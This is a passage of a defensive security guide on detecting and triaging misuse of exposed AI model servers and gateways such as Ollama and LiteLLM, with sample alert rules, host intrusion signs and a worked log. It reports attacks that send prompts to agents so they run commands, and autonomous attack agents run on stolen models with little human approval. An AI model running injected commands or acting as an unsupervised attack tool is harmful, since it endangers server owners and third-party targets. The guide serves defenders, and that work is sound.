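Again, one request is enough to raise an alert. Decoding matters because some requests to the Danish decoys wrote the slashes in file paths as `%2f`. Zenity Labs states that a web address combined with `"insecure": true` should never occur in a legitimate download, but a company with an unencrypted internal registry could legitimately send that combination. Downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face also include a host name, so owners who use the site should add its host name to the approved list.

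The rule needs the request body, which the default logs omit. The owner can have the proxy record bodies for these three paths only, which keeps ordinary prompts out of the log. The rule cannot detect a harmful model that has an ordinary name and comes from an approved registry.

The third rule looks for someone testing what a gateway offers, without needing the text of the prompts.

```
IF   one key or address gets answers from 5 or more models
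     within 10 minutes
AND  every prompt is under 100 tokens and every answer under 20
AND  the caller is not a known health check
THEN put it on today's review list
```

A developer comparing models or a new monitoring tool will also trigger this rule. It misses a stranger who tests only one model, so it is of little use on a server that has only one. Ollama's log contains neither model names nor token counts, so an owner relying on it could instead look for several short successful calls to `/api/generate` or `/api/chat` from an address that has never called before, although this is a weaker test.

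The last rule is for keys that cost money.

```
EVERY 5 MINUTES, for each key:
IF   tokens in the past hour are more than 3 times the highest
     total for this hour of the week in the baseline
     AND more than 200,000
OR   5 or more addresses that are new for this key
     used it in the past hour
THEN alert at once
```

The minimum of 200,000 tokens prevents alerts when a nearly idle key goes from ten requests to forty. Batch jobs, product launches, and staff who move to a new office or VPN will still trigger the rule. A thief who stays just below the threshold will go unnoticed. If token counts aren't available, the owner can use total request time instead.

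A rule based on request rate may catch a flood that slows the server down, but it will usually miss tampering, so none of the first three rules relies on one. *Ollama Excessive API Requests*, a ready-made rule for Splunk's log-analysis software, raises an alert when one client sends more than 120 requests in five minutes. A decoy in Lenhard's network received, on average, fewer than four requests every five minutes from all callers combined. In the Danish study, the typical address sent a decoy only two or three requests in total. The busiest address GreyNoise recorded made 49,955 sessions in eleven days, an average of about 16 every five minutes across all of GreyNoise's decoys.

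Splunk's rule for endpoint scans, *Ollama Possible API Endpoint Scan Reconnaissance*, has the same weakness. It requires more than 120 requests as well as several different paths, so a stranger who tries every Ollama path once will not trigger it. Splunk leaves both rules off by default. When switched on, they add a low-scoring event to a client's record without alerting anyone directly, which suits such weak evidence.

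### Setting a baseline

A *baseline* is a record of normal use that a rule compares with new activity. The owner should start measuring after closing the service to strangers. A baseline from the exposure window would include their requests, so the growth rule would not raise an alert for the same level of abuse.

Four weeks is a reasonable baseline period because it includes each weekday several times and usually a month-end. For each key, the owner should record requests, tokens, models, source addresses and hours of use. Totals for the whole service are less useful. If a key that normally uses 20,000 tokens a day uses 500,000, its use rises 25-fold, but the total for a service that normally handles 10 million tokens a day rises by less than 5%.

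The growth rule uses a multiple of the highest past value because new records are common. If use has no trend, this Monday's 10 a.m. total has a one-in-five chance of exceeding those of the previous four Mondays. A week has 168 hours, so alerting on every new record would produce about 34 false alarms a week for each key. Requiring three times the old record removes most of them. Services with only a handful of users don't need statistics, because a list of who calls from where will reveal a stranger sooner.

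Before turning on a rule, the owner should run it over the past month's logs and count the alerts it would have raised. If the rules together would have raised 40 alerts a day and the owner has time to check only five, the thresholds need to change, or the weaker signals should go to a daily review. Splunk lists deployment pipelines, monitoring tools and several users behind one address as likely causes of false alarms. Adding a known job to an exception list is better than raising the threshold for everyone, as long as the exception covers only that job's address and paths.

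Each rule also needs a live test. For the first rule, the owner can use a phone connection outside the approved list to send a delete request for a model that doesn't exist. This changes nothing on the server. If the firewall blocks the request, the owner can test from an unapproved machine inside the network.

If the baseline updates itself, a thief who increases use slowly will raise the threshold too. The owner should therefore keep the data from the original four weeks and compare current use with it every month. Some growth will have an obvious cause, such as new staff or a new application, and the owner should look into the rest.

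### Valid keys and many addresses

When a thief uses an employee's key, the gateway accepts it and the usage table lists each request under the employee's name. A rule about placeholder keys won't match, and the thief doesn't need to call an admin route. The remaining signs are changes in behaviour, such as new addresses, unusual hours, models the employee has never used or more tokens. Even these changes may be small, because the resale services that Tredger describes pool stolen credentials, which would let a reseller spread customers over many keys so that usage of each key rises only a little.

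Limits matter as much as alerts. LiteLLM can set a spending cap for each key, which stops the loss even if nobody has recognised the thief. The owner can also plant a decoy key with no budget in a configuration file that no program uses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to try that key, so a single attempt should raise an alert.

The owner also has to set spending alerts and limits in the provider's account, because no local rule can detect someone using a stolen provider key elsewhere.

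Attackers who use many addresses defeat any rule that counts requests per address. About 65% of the addresses in the Danish study contacted only one of the four decoys, which could mean that some campaigns divide the work among many machines. Lists of bad addresses have the same problem, since each new address has no record of abuse.

Other details can link the addresses. The callback campaign reported by GreyNoise used 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same fingerprint, a short code that summarises how client software builds its web requests. The client's self-reported name is less reliable. The senders in Zenity Labs' callback study rotated through 21 browser names, although several of the names contained the same kind of punctuation error. An owner without fingerprinting tools can group requests by model name, callback domain or, if the service stores it, the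 keyed prompt fingerprint.

Grouping stops working when the attacker changes tools. The first two sample rules are less vulnerable because a single request can trigger them, regardless of how many addresses the attacker has.

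## Signs of an intruder on the machine and the network

An alert about a request shows what a stranger asked the service to do, but often not whether the request succeeded. The evidence for that is on the machine and the network, in programs that started, files that changed and connections that went out. In August 2026 Microsoft published a detailed account of this evidence from the three intrusions it had investigated.

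### Three intrusions, event by event

The first victim ran a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft has high confidence that the exposed gateway was the likely entry point, and says the activity is consistent with the combined use of two flaws. CVE-2026-42271, in LiteLLM's MCP test feature, lets a logged-in user run commands. CVE-2026-48710, in the web framework Starlette, can remove the need to log in. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026), the LiteLLM flaw affects versions from 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7, so an owner can check the version to see whether this route was open.

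The first visible event was the gateway process starting shells and Python. One command read `/proc/1/environ`, a Linux file that lists the *environment* of process 1, meaning the settings it received when it started. In a container, process 1 is often the service itself, and its environment often includes its keys. The command picked out entries containing words such as "master", "token" and "password" and sent them to the intruders. It had three ways to send them, in case one failed because a tool was missing or the network blocked it.

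The gateway process also downloaded a program into `/tmp`, named it `python3` and started it with arguments like those of supervisord, a common Linux service manager. The program checked whether it could get administrator rights without a password, listed the open ports and looked for rival miners. The intruders then tuned the processor for mining and rewrote the scheduled tasks to remove other miners' entries.

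Another Python command used the database password from that environment to copy the gateway's tables of models and keys, then sent the contents out in small encoded pieces. The intruders added an SSH key to a service account so that they could keep logging in without a password. They also marked files as *immutable*, so even an administrator has to remove the mark before deleting them.

In the RAGFlow case, the early outbound request, days before any code ran, went to Burp Collaborator, which security testers use to check whether a target will make such requests. Microsoft has high confidence that the exposed application was probably the way in, but low confidence about which flaw, if any, let the code run, and lists several published candidates.

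The intruders' scripts found the RAGFlow folder and wrote a hidden Python file there. They then changed `api/__init__.py`, which RAGFlow loads at start-up, so that it also loaded the hidden file. Whenever someone entered a provider key, the hidden code sent the intruders a copy. If sending failed, the code suppressed the error and RAGFlow carried on as usual. An owner who replaced a stolen key in the same installation would have given the intruders the new one as well, so the software has to be clean before the keys are changed. Microsoft saw no miner and no interactive remote shell, so a graph of processor load would not have revealed the theft.

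Kestra is designed to run tasks that its users define, including scripts. In its case study, Microsoft expresses high confidence that the intruders probably used CVE-2026-49869, which lets a stranger bypass the login, but the study's summary table lists the flaw only as relevant context. The intruders had Kestra run their own workflow, which started two shell sessions close together.

Most of the intruder's activity took place in the second session. The intruder used the *Docker socket*, the local connection through which programs control Docker, to read the environments of other containers on the machine. The intruder then downloaded the miner XMRig from a public release source, renamed it and left it running in the background. A later workflow collected more data and stored the result in Kestra's own key-value store, where a search for unfamiliar files would not find it.

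### Evidence from decoys and another victim

The intruders Microsoft described attacked the software directly, but Wiz's decoys also recorded attacks that went through the model. Over 90 days, attackers sent prompts to agents built with tools such as LangChain and Flowise, hoping the agents could run commands. If an agent ran the command, it looked up a name under a callback domain. The name contained an IP address and a random code, so the attackers could tell which target had responded.

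Wiz saw the programs that these prompts started but did not capture the prompts, and the one in its article is a reconstruction. After a successful callback, the attackers fetched further commands from Pastebin, a public text-sharing site, so those commands did not appear in the application's logs. Successful sessions ended with XMRig in the folder of Node-RED, an automation tool.

On LiteLLM decoys, attackers tried to steal the master key, which gives administrator access to the gateway. Wiz says they read it from the running gateway's memory, but the command Wiz published starts a new Python process, which does not share that memory, so it is unclear whether it would work on a real server. The attempt is still easy to recognise because the command line contains both `litellm.proxy.proxy_server` and `master_key`.

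The attackers hid their miners where they would blend in on an AI server. One put a miner called `unicorn` in `/app/data/.claude/`. A `.claude` folder normally holds settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Another used `/tmp/.dbus-cache/`, which looks like a system cache, and deleted the folder once the miner was running. A file search would then find nothing, but Linux marks a running process as "(deleted)" when its program file is gone. Software updates also leave processes in this state until someone restarts them. If the process is suspicious, the responder should copy the program from memory before stopping the process.

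Akamai, a content-delivery and security company, analysed a miner that attackers tried to install on its AI decoy through Ollama's `/api/create`. Ollama does not normally run commands from a prompt or a model template, so the attempt doesn't show that a real server would have been infected. The miner ran from `/dev/shm`, a folder held in memory, under the names `kworker-main` and `kworker-run`, which imitate kernel workers. Real kernel workers appear in square brackets in the output of `ps` and have no program file, so a `kworker` that runs from `/dev/shm` is a fake.

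Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes a real attack on a LiteLLM server in Amazon's cloud. On 12 June 2026, the server downloaded 3.42 MB from a bare IP address and within minutes began connecting repeatedly to a mining pool. The connections used HTTPS on port 443, like ordinary web traffic, so only their destination and repetition were suspicious. SSH was a plausible way in, because the server accepted SSH connections from anywhere and had received many short connection attempts, but Darktrace had no logs from the machine itself to confirm this.

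Wiz's indicators include the same download address, which was used to deliver a miner through the LiteLLM test feature. Darktrace found no evidence that the intruders had used a LiteLLM flaw, but without process events it could not have seen the gateway start a shell. The intruders may therefore have used either SSH or the flaw. Process events could have shown which, because a program started through SSH descends from the SSH service, while one started through the flaw descends from the gateway.

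### The signals in order of value

The table ranks the signals mainly by how hard they are to explain innocently.

| Signal | Data needed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model service starts a shell, interpreter or download tool | Process events with the parent program and full command line | Worker processes, compilers, approved MCP servers or workflows |
| A program reads the service's secrets | Process events, file-access records, database query log | Start-up script, backup, administrator fixing a setting |
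| Application files change | File-change records or a comparison with the original image | Update or developer's quick fix |
| A container uses the Docker socket | Container settings, process events, socket access log | Monitoring or update tool, workflow that starts containers |
| Callback | DNS and outbound connection logs | Security test, or a user asking the service to fetch a page |
| New SSH key or scheduled task | Changes to key lists, cron and service folders | New administrator, configuration tool, certificate renewal |

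A shell started by the model service is the first sign to check because it is visible whichever flaw the intruder used. How suspicious it is depends on the product. Ollama starts a helper process to run a model, and vLLM starts Python workers and sometimes a compiler, but neither has much reason to open a shell that downloads files. LiteLLM may start a program for each MCP server that an administrator has configured to run locally. Kestra and agents that run commands start shells in normal use, so the owner has to compare each command with the approved workflows and tools. For the other products, the owner can list the child programs that run during a normal week that includes a restart, then alert on anything new.

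Process ancestry can also help test the most common innocent explanation for a shell, that somebody was debugging. A shell that an administrator opens with `docker exec` has the container software as its parent, so a shell whose parent is the gateway was not opened that way.

Microsoft's published search for this signal finds cases where a gateway starts a shell, Python or a download tool, and the command contains a term such as `database_url` or `base64`. Requiring such a term reduces false alarms, but it misses an intruder who only lists files or running programs. The owner can drop that requirement on a gateway that normally never starts a shell.

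Attempts to read secrets are nearly as strong a signal. Searching command lines for `/proc/1/environ` would have found the LiteLLM intruders early. This search can't find every intruder, because a child process normally inherits its parent's environment and can read the same keys without opening that file, and a script can open files without naming them in its command line. Linux's audit service can record access to ordinary configuration files, such as `/app/litellm_config.yaml` and `/etc/litellm/.env`, both of which attackers looked for on Wiz's decoys. In the gateway's database log, an intruder with the stolen password may appear under the gateway's usual account and address, so a new client program that copies the whole key table is a better clue.

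Checking the application files for changes would have exposed the RAGFlow hook, which ran inside the service and could steal keys without starting a suspicious child process. The program files in a container should rarely change after it starts. `docker diff` lists every file added, changed or deleted since Docker created the container, except those in folders mounted from outside. The owner should run it before replacing the container, because replacement normally removes the change and the evidence of it.

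An update is the usual innocent explanation for a changed file, but the update itself can be malicious. Trend Micro describes two poisoned LiteLLM releases that appeared 13 minutes apart. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in `proxy_server.py` and ran when the gateway started. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file, which Python processes whenever it starts, so the code ran even in programs that did not use LiteLLM. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports another attack in October 2026, in which hackers used compromised GitHub tokens to publish malicious packages on PyPI and Docker. A file that matches the official release is therefore not necessarily safe, so the owner also needs to record which version was installed and when.

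Monitoring the Docker socket starts with finding out which containers can access it. A program with full access effectively controls the machine, because it can start a container that reads the host's files. Removing unnecessary access is better than monitoring it, and an AI service without access should never show any socket activity. Process events show commands that name the socket, but a program can connect without running such a command. If a workflow tool needs Docker, a filtering proxy in front of the socket can log each request and refuse those the tool doesn't need. A workflow that normally starts one container but suddenly reads the settings of all containers warrants immediate investigation.

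Callbacks can be the earliest sign, as in the RAGFlow case, but they are weaker evidence, since a callback may mean only that the service fetched an address, not that anyone ran a command. The public callback domains `oast.fun`, `oast.me` and `oast.pro` are a good starting list because attackers used them in the LiteLLM case. The same intruders also used ordinary-looking domains, so an alert on any destination that is new for the server will catch more than a fixed list. Company security testers use the same callback services, so the owner can check whether a callback matches their schedule.

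Some malware hides its instructions on well-known sites. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports on PoeLLM, malware whose operators encoded the address of their control server in four words of a poem on GitHub and changed those words 11 times. The network company Lumen said most of the victims appeared to be running vulnerable AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Many AI servers normally connect to GitHub, so scanning is a better clue than the GitHub connection. PoeLLM turned infected servers into scanners, and serving a model doesn't require trying to connect to hundreds of unfamiliar machines.

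New keys and scheduled tasks come last because they often appear after the intruder has taken something, and because administrators' tools make similar changes. But if no person ever logs in to a service account, a new SSH key for it is almost certainly hostile. Monitoring the key file itself is better than searching command lines, since a script can add a key without mentioning the file in its command.

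One such artefact usually means there are others. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes malware that combines an SSH key, a running program and a scheduled watchdog task, so removing one doesn't end the infection. Each copy of the program also has a different hash, so searching for a published hash will miss it.

Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) describes a backdoor with five ways of surviving a restart. The malware installs a service whose stop command does nothing, adds scheduled tasks and inserts a line near the top of every Python file in the user's home folder. With administrator rights, it also injects code into Python programs that are already running. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, did the analysis, which appeared on a small site, so the details need checking against the suspect machine. One useful test based on the analysis is whether dozens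 of unrelated Python files changed in the same minute, since a developer probably didn't make those edits.

### Why graphics-card load misleads

Like the processor-based miner in Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the miners that Wiz and Akamai found were versions of XMRig or similar programs that mine the currency Monero. Monero's mining method, RandomX, suits ordinary processors, so a graph of graphics-card use can stay flat while the miner runs around the clock.

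An alert for very high processor load may fail too. The miner that Akamai analysed used at most 50% of the processor, so it would not have set off an alert at 90%. Half the processor is still a high load for a server that runs its models on graphics cards and has no users at night. A load that stays steady while requests rise and fall is a better warning sign than a high peak. Total load is less useful on a small server that runs models on the processor, so the owner has to measure each program's load separately.

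The LiteLLM intruders left a more specific trace when they loaded `msr`, a Linux module that gives access to low-level processor settings, with writes enabled. Miners do this to speed up the RandomX mining algorithm. Most production servers have no reason to do it, though someone running an approved performance test might.

Unauthorised use of a model puts load on the graphics cards, but the load looks the same whether the model is planning an attack on another company or summarising a report. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that between March and May 2026, three operators used decoys as the model behind offensive tools, including two automated penetration-testing frameworks. Using stolen provider keys puts no load on the owner's machine.

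Comparing load with the request log still helps. If the graphics cards were busy for nine hours overnight but the logged requests cover only two, something else used them for the other seven, perhaps a training job, a request that bypassed the log or a miner that does use graphics cards. The owner should count the time when requests overlap only once, because vLLM handles many at the same time and their durations can add up to far more than the elapsed time. If the log covers all nine hours, the owner still needs to find out who sent the requests.

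### When an intrusion looks like routine work

The same difficulty affects the other signals, because AI workloads often do things that would be alarming on an ordinary server. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an intrusion in Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's system for running large numbers of containers. A malicious package arrived in a container running a model, and 86 seconds later the container's cloud credentials had left the cluster. The intruder did not need a published software flaw or a way to break out of the container.

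Security teams had learned to ignore two events that could have raised suspicion. The first was the installation of a Python package in a running container, which happens thousands of times a day across large AI installations when frameworks fetch missing parts. The second was a request to the *cloud metadata service*, an internal address that gives a machine temporary credentials for the cloud account. AI services use it legitimately to reach storage and other resources, and a hostile request has the same address and headers as a normal one.

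Sharma and Sedai give few details of the incident, and one case cannot show how common such speed is. Their explanation still applies to any owner who has silenced an alert because it kept going off. The remedy is to make the behaviour that triggers the alert rarer. If the owner installs all packages when building the container image, a package installation in a running container becomes unusual enough to alert on. Network rules can also block the metadata service for containers that don't need it. In the production data Sharma and Sedai cite, 51% of the identities assigned to workloads were completely inactive. The owner can delete such identities or, failing that, alert on any use of them.

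When neither event can be made rare, the order of events can distinguish an intrusion from routine work. The times in this rule are starting points.

```
IF   a running container installs a package,
     or its model service starts an unexpected shell
AND  within 10 minutes the same container asks the
     metadata service for credentials
AND  within another 10 minutes it connects to an address
     it has not contacted in the past 30 days
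THEN alert at once
```

A first deployment or a new storage location can trigger the rule by accident. It misses a malicious package that was already in the image, an intruder who waits an hour, and data sent to a familiar site such as GitHub. Even when the rule works, 86 seconds is too short for a person to read the alert and stop the theft. Stopping it requires a restriction already in place, such as an outbound firewall that allows only approved destinations.

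The alert still limits what the thief can do next, and the cloud audit log may show where the credentials went. The day after mining began on Darktrace's LiteLLM server, someone used a separate account's access key from an address in Vietnam, although that account's activity normally came from Amazon addresses. The caller tried to list and run AI models and to create a new user. Darktrace could not link this to the miner, but credentials used from an unfamiliar network need an immediate response whatever happened on the server.

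## Telling harmless scanning from unauthorised use and intrusion

*Triage* is the step between an alert and a response, where a responder decides how serious an event is and how quickly to act. The responder rarely has all the facts by then, so it helps to ask the same questions in the same order every time.

### Five questions

1. Did the service answer the request? A status code in the 200s usually means that it did, while 401 or 403 means that it refused. Requests to admin or tool-test routes need a closer look even when they end in an error, because a command may run before the error occurs.
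2. Did it generate text? The signs are a successful call to a path such as `/api/chat`, a reply that took several seconds and, on a gateway, a count of output tokens. A quick success on `/api/generate` may mean only that someone loaded a model, because Ollama writes nothing in reply to an empty prompt.
3. Did the request change anything? Comparing the list of models with a saved copy is more reliable than reading the status code. On a gateway, the responder should also compare keys, users and settings.
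4. Did a program start or an outbound connection follow? An unexplained program points to host compromise. A connection alone may be only a model download, which is tampering.
5. What could the service reach? The configuration answers this better than the logs do. Documents, provider keys, cloud credentials and access to other machines all make a case more urgent, whatever its level.

The responder should ask all five questions even after a "no", because intruders can skip levels. An answer may also be "unknown" rather than "no", since an owner who keeps no process events cannot rule out that a program started. If a stranger reached the tool-test route of a vulnerable gateway and nobody recorded process events, the owner should treat the case as a host compromise until other evidence rules it out.

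| Level | Deciding evidence | Urgency | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, refused | The service rejected every request | None; a weekly count is enough | Leave it in the log |
| Probing, answered | The service replied, but generated no text and changed nothing | Within a few hours | Close the access and search the log for other outside callers |
| Unauthorised use | The service generated text for a stranger | Within a few hours for test prompts; at once for paid models, searchable documents or attacks on others | Close the access and disable any key the stranger used |
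| Tampering | A model or setting changed, or the service downloaded something for a stranger | At once | Close the access and take the changed model out of use without deleting it |
| Host compromise | A program started that nobody can explain | At once, at any hour | Cut the machine off from the network but leave it running |

The limit of a few hours comes from the reseller that tested servers 2 to 8 hours after public scans found them.

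### What strangers want the model for

The most detailed account of resale is Cohen and Fogel's investigation of Operation Bizarre Bazaar for the security firm Pillar Security. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the firm's decoys recorded about 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. In their reconstruction, bots scanned the internet for open AI services, and machines linked to a website called silver.inc tested them. The site then sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

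Cohen and Fogel attribute the operation to someone who uses the name "Hecker", but the evidence is weaker than their confident wording suggests. The site's administration page displayed a greeting with that name, but anyone who controlled the page could have written it. The site also shared Cloudflare nameservers and e-mail policy records with another service, nexeonai.com. Cloudflare gives the same nameservers to many unrelated customers, so sharing them is weak evidence by itself. The link between the scanning and the testing depends partly on timing, and Cohen and Fogel accept that silver.inc may simply have read public scan results.

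The size of the operation is uncertain too. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* links all 35,000 sessions to it, but Cohen and Fogel report that a separate campaign against MCP servers produced 60% of attack traffic by late January. Wiz's threat database entry (2026) also names Hecker, but it cites only Pillar's article, so it does not independently confirm the attribution.

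An owner should respond in the same way whoever resells the access. There is independent support for the existence of a resale market. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google has seen a division of labour between intruders who obtain access and "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool and resell it.

Other strangers use the model as part of an attack tool. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, describes one such tool, which the security firm Sysdig observed on an open Ollama server on 12 June 2026. The tool gave the model one narrow job at a time, such as identifying a target's software, writing a test exploit or picking passwords out of a stolen file. In one version, the model could only propose attacks, and separate code checked whether they had worked. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and three more on 14 June lasted roughly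 six and a half hours in total.

Every target was on a private network or in a practice lab's address range, and the developer kept rewriting the tool during the first session. Clark therefore leaves open whether the tool was meant for legitimate work, though building it on someone else's server was still theft. The server's owner would have noticed only a higher load and an open port.

In the Sysdig case, the tool requested at least seven models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that an Ollama server does not have. A run of "not found" errors on `/api/chat` can therefore mean that someone has redirected a tool written for another provider. The tool's instructions also repeatedly described the work as an authorised test, so such wording in a stored prompt is not evidence of permission.

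A more aggressive agent reached a decoy run by the security firm Symantec in the summer of 2026. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and included about 74 tools for jobs such as scanning the internet, stealing databases and managing botnets. The decoy ran none of these tools, so the capture shows what the operators intended but not whether they succeeded. The decoy also logged over 127,000 requests, but that total reveals little about the agent because, according to Markovic, most were reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for configuration files.

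Some users have more ordinary motives. Zenity found a group that had used up its paid credits and was sending work to an exposed server whenever its usual providers failed. A server used as a backup may sit idle for days between bursts, so a quiet week does not show that the unauthorised use has stopped.

Someone sending prompts to an exposed server may not know that it belongs to someone else. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy that somebody had added to a collection of "free" models. The decoy then received a real coding session, including its history and the contents of file listings. An owner who reads stored prompts may therefore be looking at the private work of someone who was deceived.

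### When the target is someone else

A case is urgent if someone is using the model to attack other people, even if the owner has lost no data. The attack may still be under way, and its targets may not know about it. In March 2026, Zenity Labs caught an operator sending a decoy server the instructions for Strix, an automated penetration-testing agent, with a live French auction site as the target. The operator repeatedly told the agent to retry before the researchers blocked the attempt. The owner of a real server could have interrupted such an attack by closing a port.

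The attacker may move to another open server within minutes, so closing one port may not protect the target. The owner may also hold evidence that nobody else has. Clark reports that the most frequent job in the Sysdig case, which ran well over a hundred times, was extracting passwords and keys from stolen files. If those files had come from real victims, the server's stored prompts would have contained the victims' passwords. Deleting the prompts during cleanup would then destroy the best means of warning the victims, which is a duty with its own rules and deadlines.

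When an attacker uses an exposed AI service to attack another target, the address the target sees depends on the service. If the service only runs a model, the attacker's own software contacts the target, so the target's logs contain the attacker's address. If the service is an agent that runs tools itself, the target sees the owner's address and may complain to the owner or the hosting company.

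An owner who stores no prompts can still look for very large requests. The Strix prompt was 140,000 characters long, while a typed question is rarely more than a few hundred. nginx's standard log format doesn't include request size, but the owner can add it with the variable `$request_length`. Coding assistants also send large requests, so a large request is a reason to investigate the caller but doesn't prove an attack.

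### A worked example

All the requests in this invented log come from one outside address, 203.0.113.7. They reached an Ollama server through a reverse proxy that records each reply's size and each request's duration. Line 7 summarises 6,000 similar requests.

```
 #  Time (UTC)   Request             Status   Bytes   Seconds
 1  02:14:07     GET  /              200         17       0.0
 2  02:14:08     GET  /api/version   200         20       0.0
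 3  02:14:09     GET  /api/tags      200      1,420       0.0
 4  07:40:31     POST /api/chat      404         44       0.0
 5  07:40:39     POST /api/chat      200        612       5.8
 6  09:01:50     POST /api/chat      200      1,904       6.2
 7  09:02-19:02  POST /api/chat      200     ~1,900      ~6.0
 8  19:20:45     POST /api/create    200         95       0.9
 9  19:20:47     GET  /api/tags      200      1,775       0.0
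10  19:21:03     POST /api/chat      200      2,210       7.4
```

Lines 1 to 3 show answered probing. The stranger has learned that Ollama is running, which version it is and which models it has. The level stays at answered probing on line 4, where the stranger asks for a model that isn't there.

The case becomes unauthorised use on line 5 because the server generated text for a stranger. The prompts this owner stores show that the request was a riddle about sheep. Without them, line 5 would look like any short chat, but the level would be the same. The gap of about five and a half hours after line 3 fits the pattern of a reseller testing a newly listed server, but it is weak evidence of resale because the user may simply have stopped for the night.

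Line 7 makes the case more urgent but does not change its level. At six seconds each, 6,000 requests take up the full ten hours. On a server that handles one request at a time, staff would have had to wait behind the stranger's requests all day.

Line 8 looks like tampering, although a status of 200 doesn't prove that the server created a model. The model list returned on line 9 is 355 bytes longer than the one on line 3, which is roughly one extra entry. Unless a colleague added a model that day, the stranger's request probably worked. Checking the list itself would show whether it did, and the stored request body, if there is one, would show what the new model came from.

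The log contains no evidence of host compromise. A process event showing that Ollama started a shell at about 19:20 would justify reclassifying the incident as one. An outbound connection to an unfamiliar address at that time would make tampering more likely and justify an immediate check of running programs. The incident would also be more urgent if the `from` field on line 8 named a system file, if the stored prompts named a real company as a target, or if the server ran a version older than 0.17.1, which has the known memory-reading flaw.

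If the model list were unchanged and the reply on line 8 contained an error, the case would drop back to unauthorised use. If an employee confirmed sending all the requests from a hotel, there would be no intruder in this log, but anyone else could still reach the server. Missing records should not lower the level.

### Estimating the loss

For a model that runs on the owner's hardware, the basic loss is machine time. Suppose a gateway's usage table attributes 90 million output tokens to strangers, and the server produces 2,500 tokens a second under full load:

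```
90,000,000 tokens / 2,500 tokens per second = 36,000 seconds
36,000 seconds / 3,600 = 10 hours
```

Without token counts, the owner can add up request durations. In the worked example, 6,000 requests of six seconds each also come to ten hours, if they ran one after another.

If renting the machine costs $20 an hour, ten hours cost $200. If the owner bought the machine and it draws 5 kilowatts, the owner pays directly only for 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The owner may care more about the work that staff couldn't do during that time.

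The token calculation usually gives a minimum time. It leaves out the time the server spends processing prompts, and attack agents send their full instructions, conversation and tool definitions with every request. At four characters per token, the Strix prompt is about 35,000 tokens. A server also produces fewer total tokens per second when it is handling only a few requests, so the same output would have taken longer than ten hours.

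Unauthorised use of a paid provider's models can run up a bill. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, 90 million would cost $900. If the strangers sent 6,000 prompts as long as the Strix one, the 210 million input tokens would add $420 at $2 per million.

The owner's hardware also limits the loss, because a machine can run for at most 24 hours a day. A provider can serve far more requests at once, so the charges can grow until they reach a spending cap or a rate limit. In 2024, Sysdig estimated a worst case of $46,000 a day. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Google and Mandiant had seen charges above $100,000 in a single day. At $10 per million tokens, $100,000 buys 10 billion tokens, as much as 46 of the servers in the example could produce in a day at full speed.

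Those victims had mostly lost cloud credentials or keys, so their bills are a poor guide for the owner of a bare model server. However, if the server is signed in to Ollama's cloud service, strangers can add to the owner's bill by using cloud models. These run on Ollama's hardware, so the local graphics cards can stay idle while charges build up. The access log doesn't distinguish cloud models from local ones, so the owner should check the account's usage page before concluding that strangers' use cost nothing.

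### False alarms

If an unfamiliar caller might be a colleague, the responder should ask that person, by phone or in person, whether they sent those requests at that time. Asking only whether the key is theirs isn't enough, because someone who stole the key would be using it too.

Batch jobs produce long runs of similar requests, often at night. A regular pattern doesn't show that a run is harmless, since an attack tool described by Sysdig reused the same instructions word for word dozens of times. To confirm a batch job, the responder needs a schedule that matches the times of the requests and a person who can say what the job does. For a company's own security test, the responder needs whoever ordered it to confirm the dates and source addresses.

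Some of the probing comes from research scanners. Censys publishes the address ranges it scans from, and checking a visitor's address against them is safer than trusting the name its software reports. Requests for only a version or a model list are consistent with research scanning, but thousands of prompts are not.

Much of the remaining traffic has nothing to do with AI. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that received more than 113,000 requests in a month, of which 23% were aimed at finding or exploiting AI services. The search engine Shodan found the decoy within three hours, and requests testing what it could do began an hour later. A harmless research scan can therefore still lead attackers to a server, so an owner who sees that the server answered one should close the access.

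### Cases closed too early

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a series of events because each one looked minor. Suppose four people on a rota each see one part of the worked log. The first dismisses the model list as scanning, the second dismisses the riddle as a test, and the third assumes the 6,000 prompts are a batch job. The fourth ignores a single request to create a model because they see no sign of damage. Each decision is understandable, but nobody has noticed that the same address went from probing to tampering in about 17 hours.

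Attackers who change addresses make it harder to connect their requests. Markovic reports that a day after the agent's instructions reached Symantec's decoy, a different address sent a disguised script for installing a cryptocurrency miner. A search for the original address would have missed it. Even plain inventory requests can be preparation for an attack. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* describes a campaign that systematically catalogued exposed models between October 2025 and January 2026.

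Responders can reduce this risk by grouping alerts by service instead of by address. They should put all alerts for one service from the past 14 days into a single case and apply the five questions to the whole case. The 14-day window is a judgement, chosen because the RAGFlow intruders waited several days between their first callback and running code.

Before closing a case, the responder should confirm from an outside connection that strangers can no longer reach the service. In the case notes, the responder should answer each question and name the record that supports the answer, or state that no such record exists. For example, the miner on the LiteLLM server that Darktrace investigated showed that the host was compromised, but not how the intruder got in. A case like that should stay open until the owner has found the intruder's route or closed every plausible one.

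## Cutting access and preserving evidence in the first hours

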